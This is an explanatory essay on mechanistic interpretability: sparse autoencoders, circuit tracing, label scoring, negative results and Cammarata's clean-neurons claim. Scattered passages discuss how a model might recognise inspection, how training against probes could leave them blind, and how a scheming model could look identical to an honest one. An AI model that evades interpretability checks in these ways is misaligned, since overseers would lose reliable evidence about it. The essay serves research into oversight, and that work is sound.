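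One of Hacking's reasons comes from his first experience in a laboratory. An electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets, which biologists call dense bodies. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the dots were artifacts of the instrument, not parts of the cell. He compared electron microscope pictures of platelet slices with pictures from a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that a stained specimen gives off. The slices were mounted on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so he could be sure he was comparing the same bit of the same cell. The dots were in the same places in both sets of pictures, and within five minutes he knew he was wrong. The two instruments rely on unrelated physics, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

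The grid is a further check because its makers know what a working microscope should show. They draw the grid large in pen and ink, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Biologists can also intervene on what they see. When they push a glass needle into a cell and turn a screw, they see fluid ooze from the tip inside the part they aimed at.

None of these checks requires knowing what the object is. Skaer's comparison established that dense bodies were real, but biochemists still had to work out their function. In 1947, by contrast, *Life* magazine put an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. One molecular biologist later remarked that nobody at the time understood genes well enough for that title to make sense.

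Interpretability does best on intervention. Anthropic's researchers could insert a new concept into a model's plan for a line of verse, as well as swap Texas for California. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* gives "green" as an example of an inserted concept. Intervening on a model is in some ways easier than working on cells. Hacking recalls bursting a cell wall with his needle and having to start again on another specimen, whereas a researcher who ruins a model's activations can reload the model and repeat the same run.

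Known specimens are harder to find for interpretability tools than for microscopes. Researchers can train small networks whose features they already know, as Elhage and colleagues did with five features in two dimensions, and check whether a tool recovers them. But this doesn't test the tool on the large model itself, whereas Skaer viewed his grid under the same lens as the cell he was studying. The closest equivalent in a large model is a problem that one team plants for another to find.

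The field is weakest on agreement between independent instruments. By 2024 and 2025, different teams mapping the features of the same AI were getting different results, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Agreement would also be weaker evidence than it was for Skaer, because probes and sparse autoencoders usually read the same activations and assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, so they could agree because they share a mistake.

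More tools will not necessarily fix this. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects the field to end up with several microscopes, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, but he means different tools for different parts of a network. Skaer's method needs two tools applied to the same part. A closer counterpart to that method would compare a reading of the activations with evidence from another source, such as the training data or the model's later behaviour. Until researchers can do that routinely, they will have trouble telling when a finding, like the globules, is an artifact of their tools. Anthropic warns that some of the mechanisms its circuit tracing reveals may be such artifacts.

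### A chip that people already understood

The newsletter Hyperdimensional agrees with Ho and Potts that complete access to a model gives researchers a head start over most natural scientists.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much such access reveals in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope, reconstructed its wiring and simulated all of its transistors, about 3,500 in total. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulation (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour. They then applied standard neuroscience methods, knowing that engineers already understood how the chip worked.

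The methods produced many apparent findings. When Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, some proved essential to one game but not to the other two. Each of these performs an elementary step that one game happened to need, so it would be misleading to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor. The activity of other transistors tracked the brightness of pixels on the screen, although they did not directly control it. A statistical search for patterns across the whole chip picked up the clock signal that keeps its parts in step, but it took someone who knew the design to recognise it.

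Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data without explaining how the chip processes information, and that more data would not have helped. This counts against the expectation that complete access leads to understanding, because they could record every transistor at every moment and switch off any they liked. That is very close to what Ho says researchers can do with a neural network.

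The study is less damaging to current interpretability research, because researchers have largely stopped treating single neurons as the units of meaning, and they can insert a concept as well as remove a part. The chip also gives some reason for optimism, because people understand it once they describe it in terms of registers, adders and instructions. Engineers had those terms from the start because they designed the chip, but nobody designed the inside of a language model, so researchers have to find the right terms.

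### When everything is already visible

The main weakness in the comparison is that germs and ultraviolet light lay beyond people's senses, while the numbers inside a neural network do not. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers to call neural networks glass boxes. "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he says in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. Emanuel Ameisen of Anthropic told IBM that the box is confusing rather than closed, and that his team regularly finds representations too abstract or subtle to interpret immediately. Better tools will not help with those representations unless they also change how people think about what they see.

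In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, argued that poor tools and a failure of imagination had made networks look more opaque than they are. Researchers had often cited one neuron in an image-recognition model that seemed to combine unrelated concepts, because it responded both to animals' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

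Hyperdimensional illustrates the idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin. The items seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them.

In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Working with modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. If that holds up, part of the apparent concept problem came from looking for the wrong kind of concept.

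But it would not show that people can learn concepts that are foreign to them. Even children understand pointedness, and GPT-2 XL is far less capable than the people reading it. In the same Hindustan Times article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also cautions that knowing some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee knowing all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

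Conitzer suggests in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that quantum physics may be near the limit of human comprehension, since people still lack a good intuitive understanding of it after a century. They nevertheless use it to design lasers. Overseers might likewise learn to predict what a system will do even if they never find its reasoning intuitive, and prediction is most of what they need.

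We can't learn from history whether some ideas are beyond all people, because the record of discoveries contains only what people have discovered. Conitzer wants to give examples of options that no human could have thought of, but as a human he can't, so he writes about ants instead.

### Germs that escape the test

Ultraviolet light is the same whether or not anyone detects it with silver chloride, but an AI model may change because of what people find in it, since developers can use the findings to decide how to train it. Unlike a germ, a model may also come to recognise when people are inspecting it.

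Germs also change in response to what people do to them, and biologists have decades of experience with this. Doctors began using penicillin widely in the 1940s, and soon many bacteria in hospitals could survive it. But penicillin selects for resistance to penicillin, and resistant bacteria are as easy to see under a microscope as any others. Bacteria would be selected for being hard to see if people killed only the ones they could see.

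Something similar can happen with malaria. Many rapid tests detect a protein called HRP2, which the most dangerous malaria parasite releases into the blood. Some of these parasites lack the gene for HRP2, so the tests can miss them. If clinics treat only the patients who test positive, parasites without the gene have an advantage and may spread through natural selection alone. Researchers working in the Peruvian Amazon reported such parasites in 2010, after rapid tests came back negative for patients whose infections were visible under a microscope.

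Health workers could detect the problem because they had a second instrument that did not rely on the same protein. They could also switch to tests for other proteins. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it kept at least one good tool out of training.

Amodei recommends roughly this in a footnote to his essay on interpretability. Developers check whether a model has learned anything beyond its training examples by testing it on examples they held back, called the test set. Amodei wants interpretability to serve as the test set for alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. He thinks developers should be very hesitant to train directly on what the tools find, and should limit how often they consult the tools while adjusting a single production model.

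Goodfire instead wants to steer training while it is under way, in a closed loop where each result feeds back into the next adjustment. It compares ordinary training to steering a bus once every few hours by looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026) describes an early demonstration in which Goodfire used probes during training to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

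Training against these probes may well produce more truthful models, but it also makes the probes poor evidence that the models are truthful, for the same reason that a clinic should not use HRP2 tests alone to check whether it has eliminated malaria. A developer that wants both truthful models and evidence of their truthfulness needs other instruments, and needs to be sure that training against the probes has not made those instruments unreliable too.

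### Two centuries, or a few years

Koch's work on anthrax came about two hundred years after Leeuwenhoek observed microbes, and biologists are still making surprising discoveries with microscopes. Undark's *Revealing the Secret Lives of Cells With Advanced Microscopy* describes a team at the Allen Institute for Cell Science that found no two cells shaped alike, even among cells of the same type. If Amodei is even roughly right about the pace of AI, interpretability researchers do not have two hundred years.

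But much of the delay in microscopy was avoidable. Newton's mistake discouraged people from making better lenses, and the first person to work out the right combination of glass kept it to himself until a competitor pirated the idea in 1758. Other instruments have caught on quickly. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months surgeons were using them to locate bullets and broken bones. Interpretability researchers also work faster than Koch could, because they do not have to wait for cultures to grow.

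A more serious difference is that the systems interpretability researchers study change quickly. The anthrax bacteria of the 1870s were much like those of the 1670s, so what one generation learned about them remained true for the next. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a map of one model's features may be of little use for its successor. Knowledge can still accumulate if the methods carry over or if different models turn out to have similar internal structures. Otherwise, researchers would keep producing good descriptions of models that developers had already replaced.

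### Ants and air conditioners

Pessimists also use comparisons, and these should be tested in the same way. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that by superintelligence he means a gap like the one between an average human and a mouse or an ant. Conitzer, a computer scientist, develops the ant comparison at length. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with ants' interests, then asks what success would look like by the ants' own standards.

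The ants' attempts to direct humans go badly in several ways. Humans who only carry out tasks that ants understand will build bridges and spear anteaters, but they never develop medicine, so they cannot stop disease from wiping out colonies. Humans who find it satisfying to kill anteaters near a colony end up farming anteaters and releasing them beside the nests. If the ants allow humans only to answer questions, the humans can report where food is but cannot explain infection. If the ants allow only actions they would recognise, the humans can lead an infected ant away from the nest but may not use an antifungal.

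The anteater farm is the most troubling case for interpretability. An ant with a perfect scanner could record every neuron in a farmer's brain and still not discover the farm, because it has no concept of farming. But ants can recognise being eaten, so a truthful forecast of how many ants the anteaters would eat next year would be enough to warn them, just as the owner of ARC's imaginary diamond needs to know only that it is gone. The fungus is harder to deal with, because a warning would not help ants that could not understand the cure.

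Conitzer acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since real ants could never have aligned anyone and did not make humans. He sets these differences aside because he is asking what alignment would look like, not how to achieve it. They matter a great deal, though, to whether instruments can help. Ants cannot build a scanner, keep records or ask a follow-up question. Language models also learn their concepts largely from human writing, whereas humans did not learn theirs from ants.

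The comparison also assumes the size of the gap. Conitzer himself considers other possibilities, including AI that is vastly superior in some respects while its general understanding remains inferior in others. Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy* objects to ranking intelligence on a line with cockroaches at one end and humans in the middle. Kevin Kelly goes further and argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. But a system that surpassed its overseers at persuasion, hacking and long-range planning would be a serious problem even if nobody could place those abilities on a single scale.

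Yudkowsky's air conditioner example supports the optimists' case more than his own. His thirteenth-century observer lacked only some physics that a teenager can now learn at school, whereas an ant can never learn physics. Much of the dispute is about whether overseers of advanced AI would be more like the observer or the ant, and neither example is evidence either way.

### What a comparison can settle

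Ritter's use of silver chloride to detect ultraviolet light is enough to refute the claim that people can never study what lies beyond their natural abilities. But the argument against relying on interpretability does not depend on that claim. It rests on premises about scale, concepts, strategy and timing, which the history of microscopes cannot settle.

Comparisons with familiar machines have similar limits. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher, says in Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019) that people need to understand only enough about a model to use it safely. She compares it to a chain saw, which she could use to cut down a tree without fully understanding how it works. That standard is sensible for many purposes, but somebody at the factory understands the chain saw and how it might injure her, while no one yet understands a large language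 model that well. Hyperdimensional mentions steam engines, which people built and ran long before anyone worked out thermodynamics. Their failures, such as a burst boiler, were easy to recognise even without a theory.

People can sometimes protect themselves with less understanding than that. In 1847, decades before Koch's work on bacteria, Ignaz Semmelweis sharply reduced deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by making doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Many colleagues rejected the idea, partly because he could not convincingly explain what the washing removed. An AI developer might also find a precaution that works before anyone can explain why, then struggle to persuade its competitors to adopt it.

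The comparison with microscopes is most useful for suggesting what researchers should try next. Skaer changed his mind about dense bodies because two unrelated instruments showed the same dots in the same square of the grid. For a comparable result in a large AI model, researchers would have to locate the same hidden computation independently with two methods that make different assumptions, neither of which was used in training. They would then have to alter that computation and correctly predict what the model would do.

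## Checking that a reading is true of the model

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model with only 512 neurons and found a feature that seemed to represent God. Astral Codex Ten uses this feature to explain the field's later disappointment. When people looked more closely at features with such precise labels, the features turned out to be less specific than they had seemed. A "God" feature might fire on any faintly religious or awe-inspiring passage, or on text with no logical connection to God.

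The label was a guess based on the examples somebody happened to read. An overseer who relies on a mislabelled feature may be worse off than one with no feature, because she may stop looking for what she thinks the feature already detects.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

For each token, a sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a network, a list of numbers *x*. It converts *x* into a list of feature strengths, *f*, and then uses *f* to compute *x̂*, an approximation of *x*.

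*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

*E* is a grid of learned weights that measures how well *x* matches each feature, and *a* sets how good the match must be before the feature counts as active. Each column of the dictionary *D* is one feature's direction, with a length of 1, and *b* is a constant that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. The list *f* is usually much longer than *x*, but ReLU sets most of its entries to zero.

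Training adjusts *E*, *a*, *D* and *b* to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first part adds up the squared differences between each activation and its reconstruction. The second part is a penalty that adds up the strengths of all *n* features and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild *x* from thousands of small contributions that nobody could interpret.

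The penalty also distorts the readings slightly. In the colour example, pure red was the point (1, 0). If λ is 0.2 and the autoencoder assigns red its true strength of 1, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.2. If it assigns 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a loss of 0.19, so training pushes the reading below its true value. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

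The reconstruction error, *x* − *x̂*, is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The network may still use that part, but no labelled feature covers it. When Anthropic's researchers trained autoencoders on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error. That year, OpenAI's researchers measured the effect of such gaps by replacing activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Hyperdimensional quotes Olah's worry that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter."

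Even a small error could hide something serious, because the loss measures how much is missing, not how important it is. If a concept contributes one ten-thousandth of the total variation, an autoencoder that misses it altogether might score 89.99% instead of 90%.

The penalty can also make a correctly labeled feature fail to fire on some inputs that its label covers, a failure that Barez and colleagues list as feature absorption. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". When "short" appears, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by using only the second feature, whose direction comes to include some of the first. The S feature then does not fire, even though "short" begins with S. A feature for deception could similarly miss some cases of deception. People would struggle to notice the missed cases, because they label a feature by looking at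 where it fires.

### From features to computations

The Claude 3 Sonnet work produced millions of features, the best known of which represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts that when the researchers amplified this feature, the model brought up the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. This was better evidence than a list of passages that activated the feature, because it showed that the feature could influence what the model wrote. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that mapping representations did not explain all of the model's computations or by itself make the model safer.

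Anthropic's circuit tracing of March 2025 uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, rather than rebuilding the activations it receives. Researchers can therefore replace the neurons with the transcoder's features to get a second model that does roughly the same job with more readable parts.

For a single prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They add a correction wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's. With both fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is the first feature's strength multiplied by a connecting weight. The researchers draw the graph, prune the weak connections and group features that seem to mean the same thing.

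Because the method copies attention from the original model, a graph cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another. A graph also explains little if most of the influence runs through the corrections. Without corrections, the best replacement for a small research model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Anthropic's team reported that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

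The model's two-step route from Dallas to Austin and its planned rhyme therefore come from the minority of prompts where the method worked well. Both are still credible, because the researchers changed the features in the original model and got the answers they expected. Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on the project, goes further and says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models decide what to write several tokens ahead "a lot of the time". A few traced examples can show that a model sometimes plans, but not how often. Outsiders have also begun to check the method. In June 2025, Goodfire published a replication by Loeffler and colleagues on a simple mechanism that people already understood.

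Other tools skip the dictionary and turn activations directly into words. The logit lens runs activations from a middle layer through the network's final step, which scores every possible next token. The highest-scoring tokens show roughly what the network would output if it stopped at that layer. Barez and colleagues also survey a newer Jacobian lens and LatentQA, which trains a language model to put activations into words. These readings are quick to understand, but a tool that can only output words will produce them even for a concept that has no word, so it is a poor way to detect the concept problem.

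### Scoring a label

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers have AI models write the labels and need a way to score them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI developed the standard method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 text that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. Using only that explanation, a second copy of GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored.

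Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes how researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through a model but explained each neuron using only the 20 that activated it most. This is efficient because most neurons are inactive most of the time, but it can miss a second meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

An explanation can also be too broad and still score well. One neuron the OpenAI team found seemed to respond to "don't stop". The research group EleutherAI points out that a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high score. EleutherAI prefers to show a language model whole passages, some that activate the feature to various degrees and some that don't, and ask which ones contain it. A label that is too broad then produces false alarms.

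*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the OpenAI explanations more strictly, checking whether each neuron fired on the concept in its explanation and on nothing else, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had many errors, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect their explanations implied.

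*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that autoencoder features were much easier to explain than neurons, as measured by these scores, even after the researchers kept only the most active neurons on each token to make the comparison fairer. This was a large part of the case for preferring features to neurons. It is strong evidence that the labels fit the features, but it doesn't show that the model uses those features.

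### A simpler tool for the same job

A reading that takes months of work and a great deal of computing should at least beat one that takes an afternoon. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that its readings from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples.

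An ordinary probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstruction, *x̂*, instead of the original activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harm.

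Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much wider comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. They chose conditions in which an autoencoder's ready-made concepts ought to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or a shift between the training and test data. Autoencoder features won on some individual datasets, but the researchers found no way of adding them to simpler methods that consistently beat those methods alone. Autoencoders also helped to spot mislabelled data, but the researchers found that simple methods could do that too.

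These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder might still find something nobody thought to look for, and tests with a deliberately hidden problem are a better measure of that ability. But the results show that an autoencoder feature is not a more reliable detector simply because it came from a map of the model's own concepts.

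### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They tested 8,064 small volumes of tissue separately, and 16 of them appeared to respond. At the threshold they used, about eight would do so by chance. When they corrected for the number of tests, the response disappeared.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. The equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of such a network. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

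Sparse autoencoders do badly on this check. When trained on language models with random weights, they produced features that automated scoring rated about as interpretable as those from trained models. One possible reason is that text is itself sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences. A random network may largely preserve that pattern, so a feature for the word "Paris" can appear even if the network has learned nothing about Paris.

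Some features from trained models clearly reflect computation that the model learned, but an average score doesn't show which ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result after randomizing parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the true features.

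Probes also need a check of this kind, and Barez and colleagues discuss one called a control task. A researcher gives every word an arbitrary label and trains the probe to predict it. If the probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its success on the real ones may come more from its own ability to learn than from what the model represents.

### The same data with another seed

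Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a number called the seed. If the features it finds belong to the model, changing the seed should make little difference to them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, changing only the random seed. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only about 30% were shared across seeds. Features that change with the seed are much less convincing as evidence of what is in the model.

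The features that differ between runs may still be real. There may be more real features than one dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method would put the total number of features here at just over three times the size of one dictionary. The total would be higher if some features are easier to find than others, and lower if some of those found are artifacts. Alternatively, the autoencoders may be dividing up the same concepts in different ways, as two atlases might draw different borders around "the Middle East".

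Either explanation gives an overseer less reason to trust a scan that finds nothing wrong. If one dictionary has no feature for sabotage, another trained with a different seed might have one. Researchers could train several dictionaries and keep only the features that recur, which would make the labels more reliable but the set of features less complete.

### Changing the model and predicting the result

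*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Intervention is the stronger test, because a feature can track a concept without affecting what the model does, but even a successful intervention may be weaker evidence than it seems.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually thorough example in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tasks to carry out on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. While looking for a used Tesla, for example, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

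A probe could often detect that the model was about to invent an action before the model wrote anything. Given one invented and one valid action, the probe would rank them correctly 80% of the time. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and broke 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering would fix about 277 of every thousand actions and break about 47.

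This result may be a success for a developer who only wants fewer errors, but steering lost much of its effect when the researchers made a minor change to how the prompt presented the actions. The direction they had found partly reflected the prompt's layout. They also found no interpretable features in existing sparse autoencoders that explained the errors.

They also looked for the parts of the network responsible for the errors. The best combination of components they tried fixed 8.9% of the errors, and another fixed 5.9% but broke 27.6% of the valid actions. Multiplying one layer's output by ten made the model invent actions, but these were strings of gibberish, whereas its natural mistakes were sensible requests for buttons that weren't there, so the experiment didn't reproduce the error they wanted to explain.

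Failed interventions can mislead too, because a network with a backup can still work after losing a part it normally relies on. When the researchers scrambled the list of actions, the model often still chose correctly. It may still have been using the list before the scrambling, because in about half of the valid steps it had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its own history.

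The logit lens gave the clue that was easiest to interpret. Words such as "Search", "Explore" and "Find" appeared in the middle of the network, which suggests that the model selected a strategy first and then a button to match it. This explanation of the mistake is plausible, but no one has yet used it to make a small change that fixes the mistake without affecting anything else.

For the same reason, the Golden Gate Bridge experiment establishes less than the Texas one. Turning a feature up far beyond its normal range shows that it can push the model towards a topic, but other directions might do the same. Replacing Texas with California tested a specific prediction, that the model would answer Sacramento, which would have been hard to get right by accident. It also helps to repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same size and confirm that nothing similar happens.

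### Useful tools or full understanding

Results like these changed what some researchers were aiming for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead start from a specific safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first, such as a probe or reading the chain of thought. It would turn to more elaborate tools only if they did better.

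The case for this change is that the field had been judging its tools by how convincing their output looked, and Google DeepMind's experience with harmful prompts showed how badly this could mislead a team. With a measurable task, researchers can tell within weeks whether they are making progress. Aghzal and colleagues note that few findings from mechanistic interpretability have led to concrete improvements in performance, which is another reason to want such tasks.

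Leo Gao of OpenAI defended full understanding the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that it matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a scheming model behaves just like one that is not scheming. He also expected real understanding to carry over better to future models than a collection of tricks would. His group had just trained small language models in which nearly every weight was zero, and found that the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. From one of these circuits, they could give a short, complete account of how the model decides whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

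Those models were tiny and very inefficient to train, so the result is a long way from applying to GPT-4, let alone to the leading systems of 2026. But Gao has a point about the stand-in tasks. Researchers can measure success on a task only if they know the right answers, and the dangerous cases are those where they don't, as in the Alignment Research Center's vault.

The pragmatists mostly give up on meeting the standard of proof set in the argument against relying on interpretability, and try to make the tools good enough to serve as one safeguard among several. Only the ambitious programme could certify a system from its internals alone, and so far it can do this only for how a model handles quotation marks. Funding both is consistent. Whether the ambitious programme deserves a large share of the money depends on how tangled networks are. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped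 convince the field that they were very tangled changed his mind.

### One neuron, one main meaning

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in large models have one main meaning and that researchers could study them directly, without first rewriting them as features. He had earlier co-authored *Zoom In*, which introduced the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and had the initial idea for OpenAI's project to explain neurons with GPT-4. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and was valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

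Cammarata now reads the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. This is his best-supported example because the new reading led to predictions that the old one would not have. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also fires for the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in the same image model that detect a pose or shape common to different kinds of object.

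He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern early in training and then extends it to related ones. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron seems to mix unrelated things if we look at it only at the end of training, but its history shows how each meaning grew out of the one before.

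Under superposition, by contrast, a network packs concepts into one neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, so the concepts that share a neuron should have nothing in common. Cammarata thought he had finally found such a neuron in a leading language model. It fired on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this passage from the essay.

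Cammarata's main evidence about language models is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts neuron poles, where a pole is either the positive or the negative direction of a neuron's activation. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar findings for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but has left the details to a technical companion paper.

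Reports of the essay often set these figures beside the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI could interpret in 2023. That figure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7%. OpenAI itself highlighted a stricter threshold, a score of at least 0.8, which just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) met.

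| Model | What researchers counted | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's explanation captures over half the variation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's explanation scores at least 0.8 | About 0.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, offshoots allowed | About 90% |

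The 1.7% measured how often GPT-4, a 2023 model, could write a short description of a neuron that let another copy of itself predict the neuron's activity. It didn't measure how many neurons had a single meaning, because a neuron with one subtle meaning would fail the test if GPT-4 didn't spot it. Part of the rise to 70% must come from better readers, which now include AI agents, and part from an easier question. The small sample matters much less, since chance would move a share of 70% in a sample of 500 by only about four percentage points either way.

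Moving from neurons to poles probably makes the task easier again. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative now counts as two clean poles, but it would once have been a textbook example of a neuron with mixed meanings. As thezvi says, nobody has shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. He still considers the essay an important update, though he thinks the excitement was excessive. One OpenAI employee called the essay a possible landmark in scientific history.

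Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He objects that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still seem to him to mix meanings. "Do it yourself", for example, is related to "iy" only through the abbreviation "DIY". Counting such indirect associations as one meaning makes it hard to tell when a neuron has more than one.

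This is a more sophisticated form of the problem with the "God" feature. People are good at finding a theme in a list, and the AI models that help them are better. Someone who studied shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin for long enough would find a connection even if the items had been chosen at random. Cammarata's audit therefore needs a control, like the dead salmon. An auditor could mix real neurons with fake ones, made by combining the top examples from several unrelated neurons, and see how many of the fakes also seem to have one main job. The figure of 90% would be strong evidence that real neurons have one main job if 5% of the fakes passed, but much weaker evidence if 60% did.

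Auditors could also run the same procedure on an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B. They could write down each neuron's meaning and ask someone who has never seen the examples to predict which new passages will activate it, as the V-shape reading did for bullet trains. They could also predict what the model would get wrong without a particular neuron, then silence that neuron and check. Cammarata suggests thinking of a neuron less as a noun and more as a gate that lets some things through and keeps others out. On that view, a reading is a claim about the neuron's effects, which only intervention can confirm.

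If the readings survive testing, they will have an advantage over every result from sparse autoencoders, because neurons are the model's own parts. A map of them has no reconstruction error and does not depend on the seed of a second network. Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, since each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing. He thinks mapping a whole network may prove simpler than extracting one vague concept, such as deception, from a mass of unexplained parts. He also thinks deception will turn out to consist of smaller pieces that nobody would know to search for. He suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that idea highly speculative.

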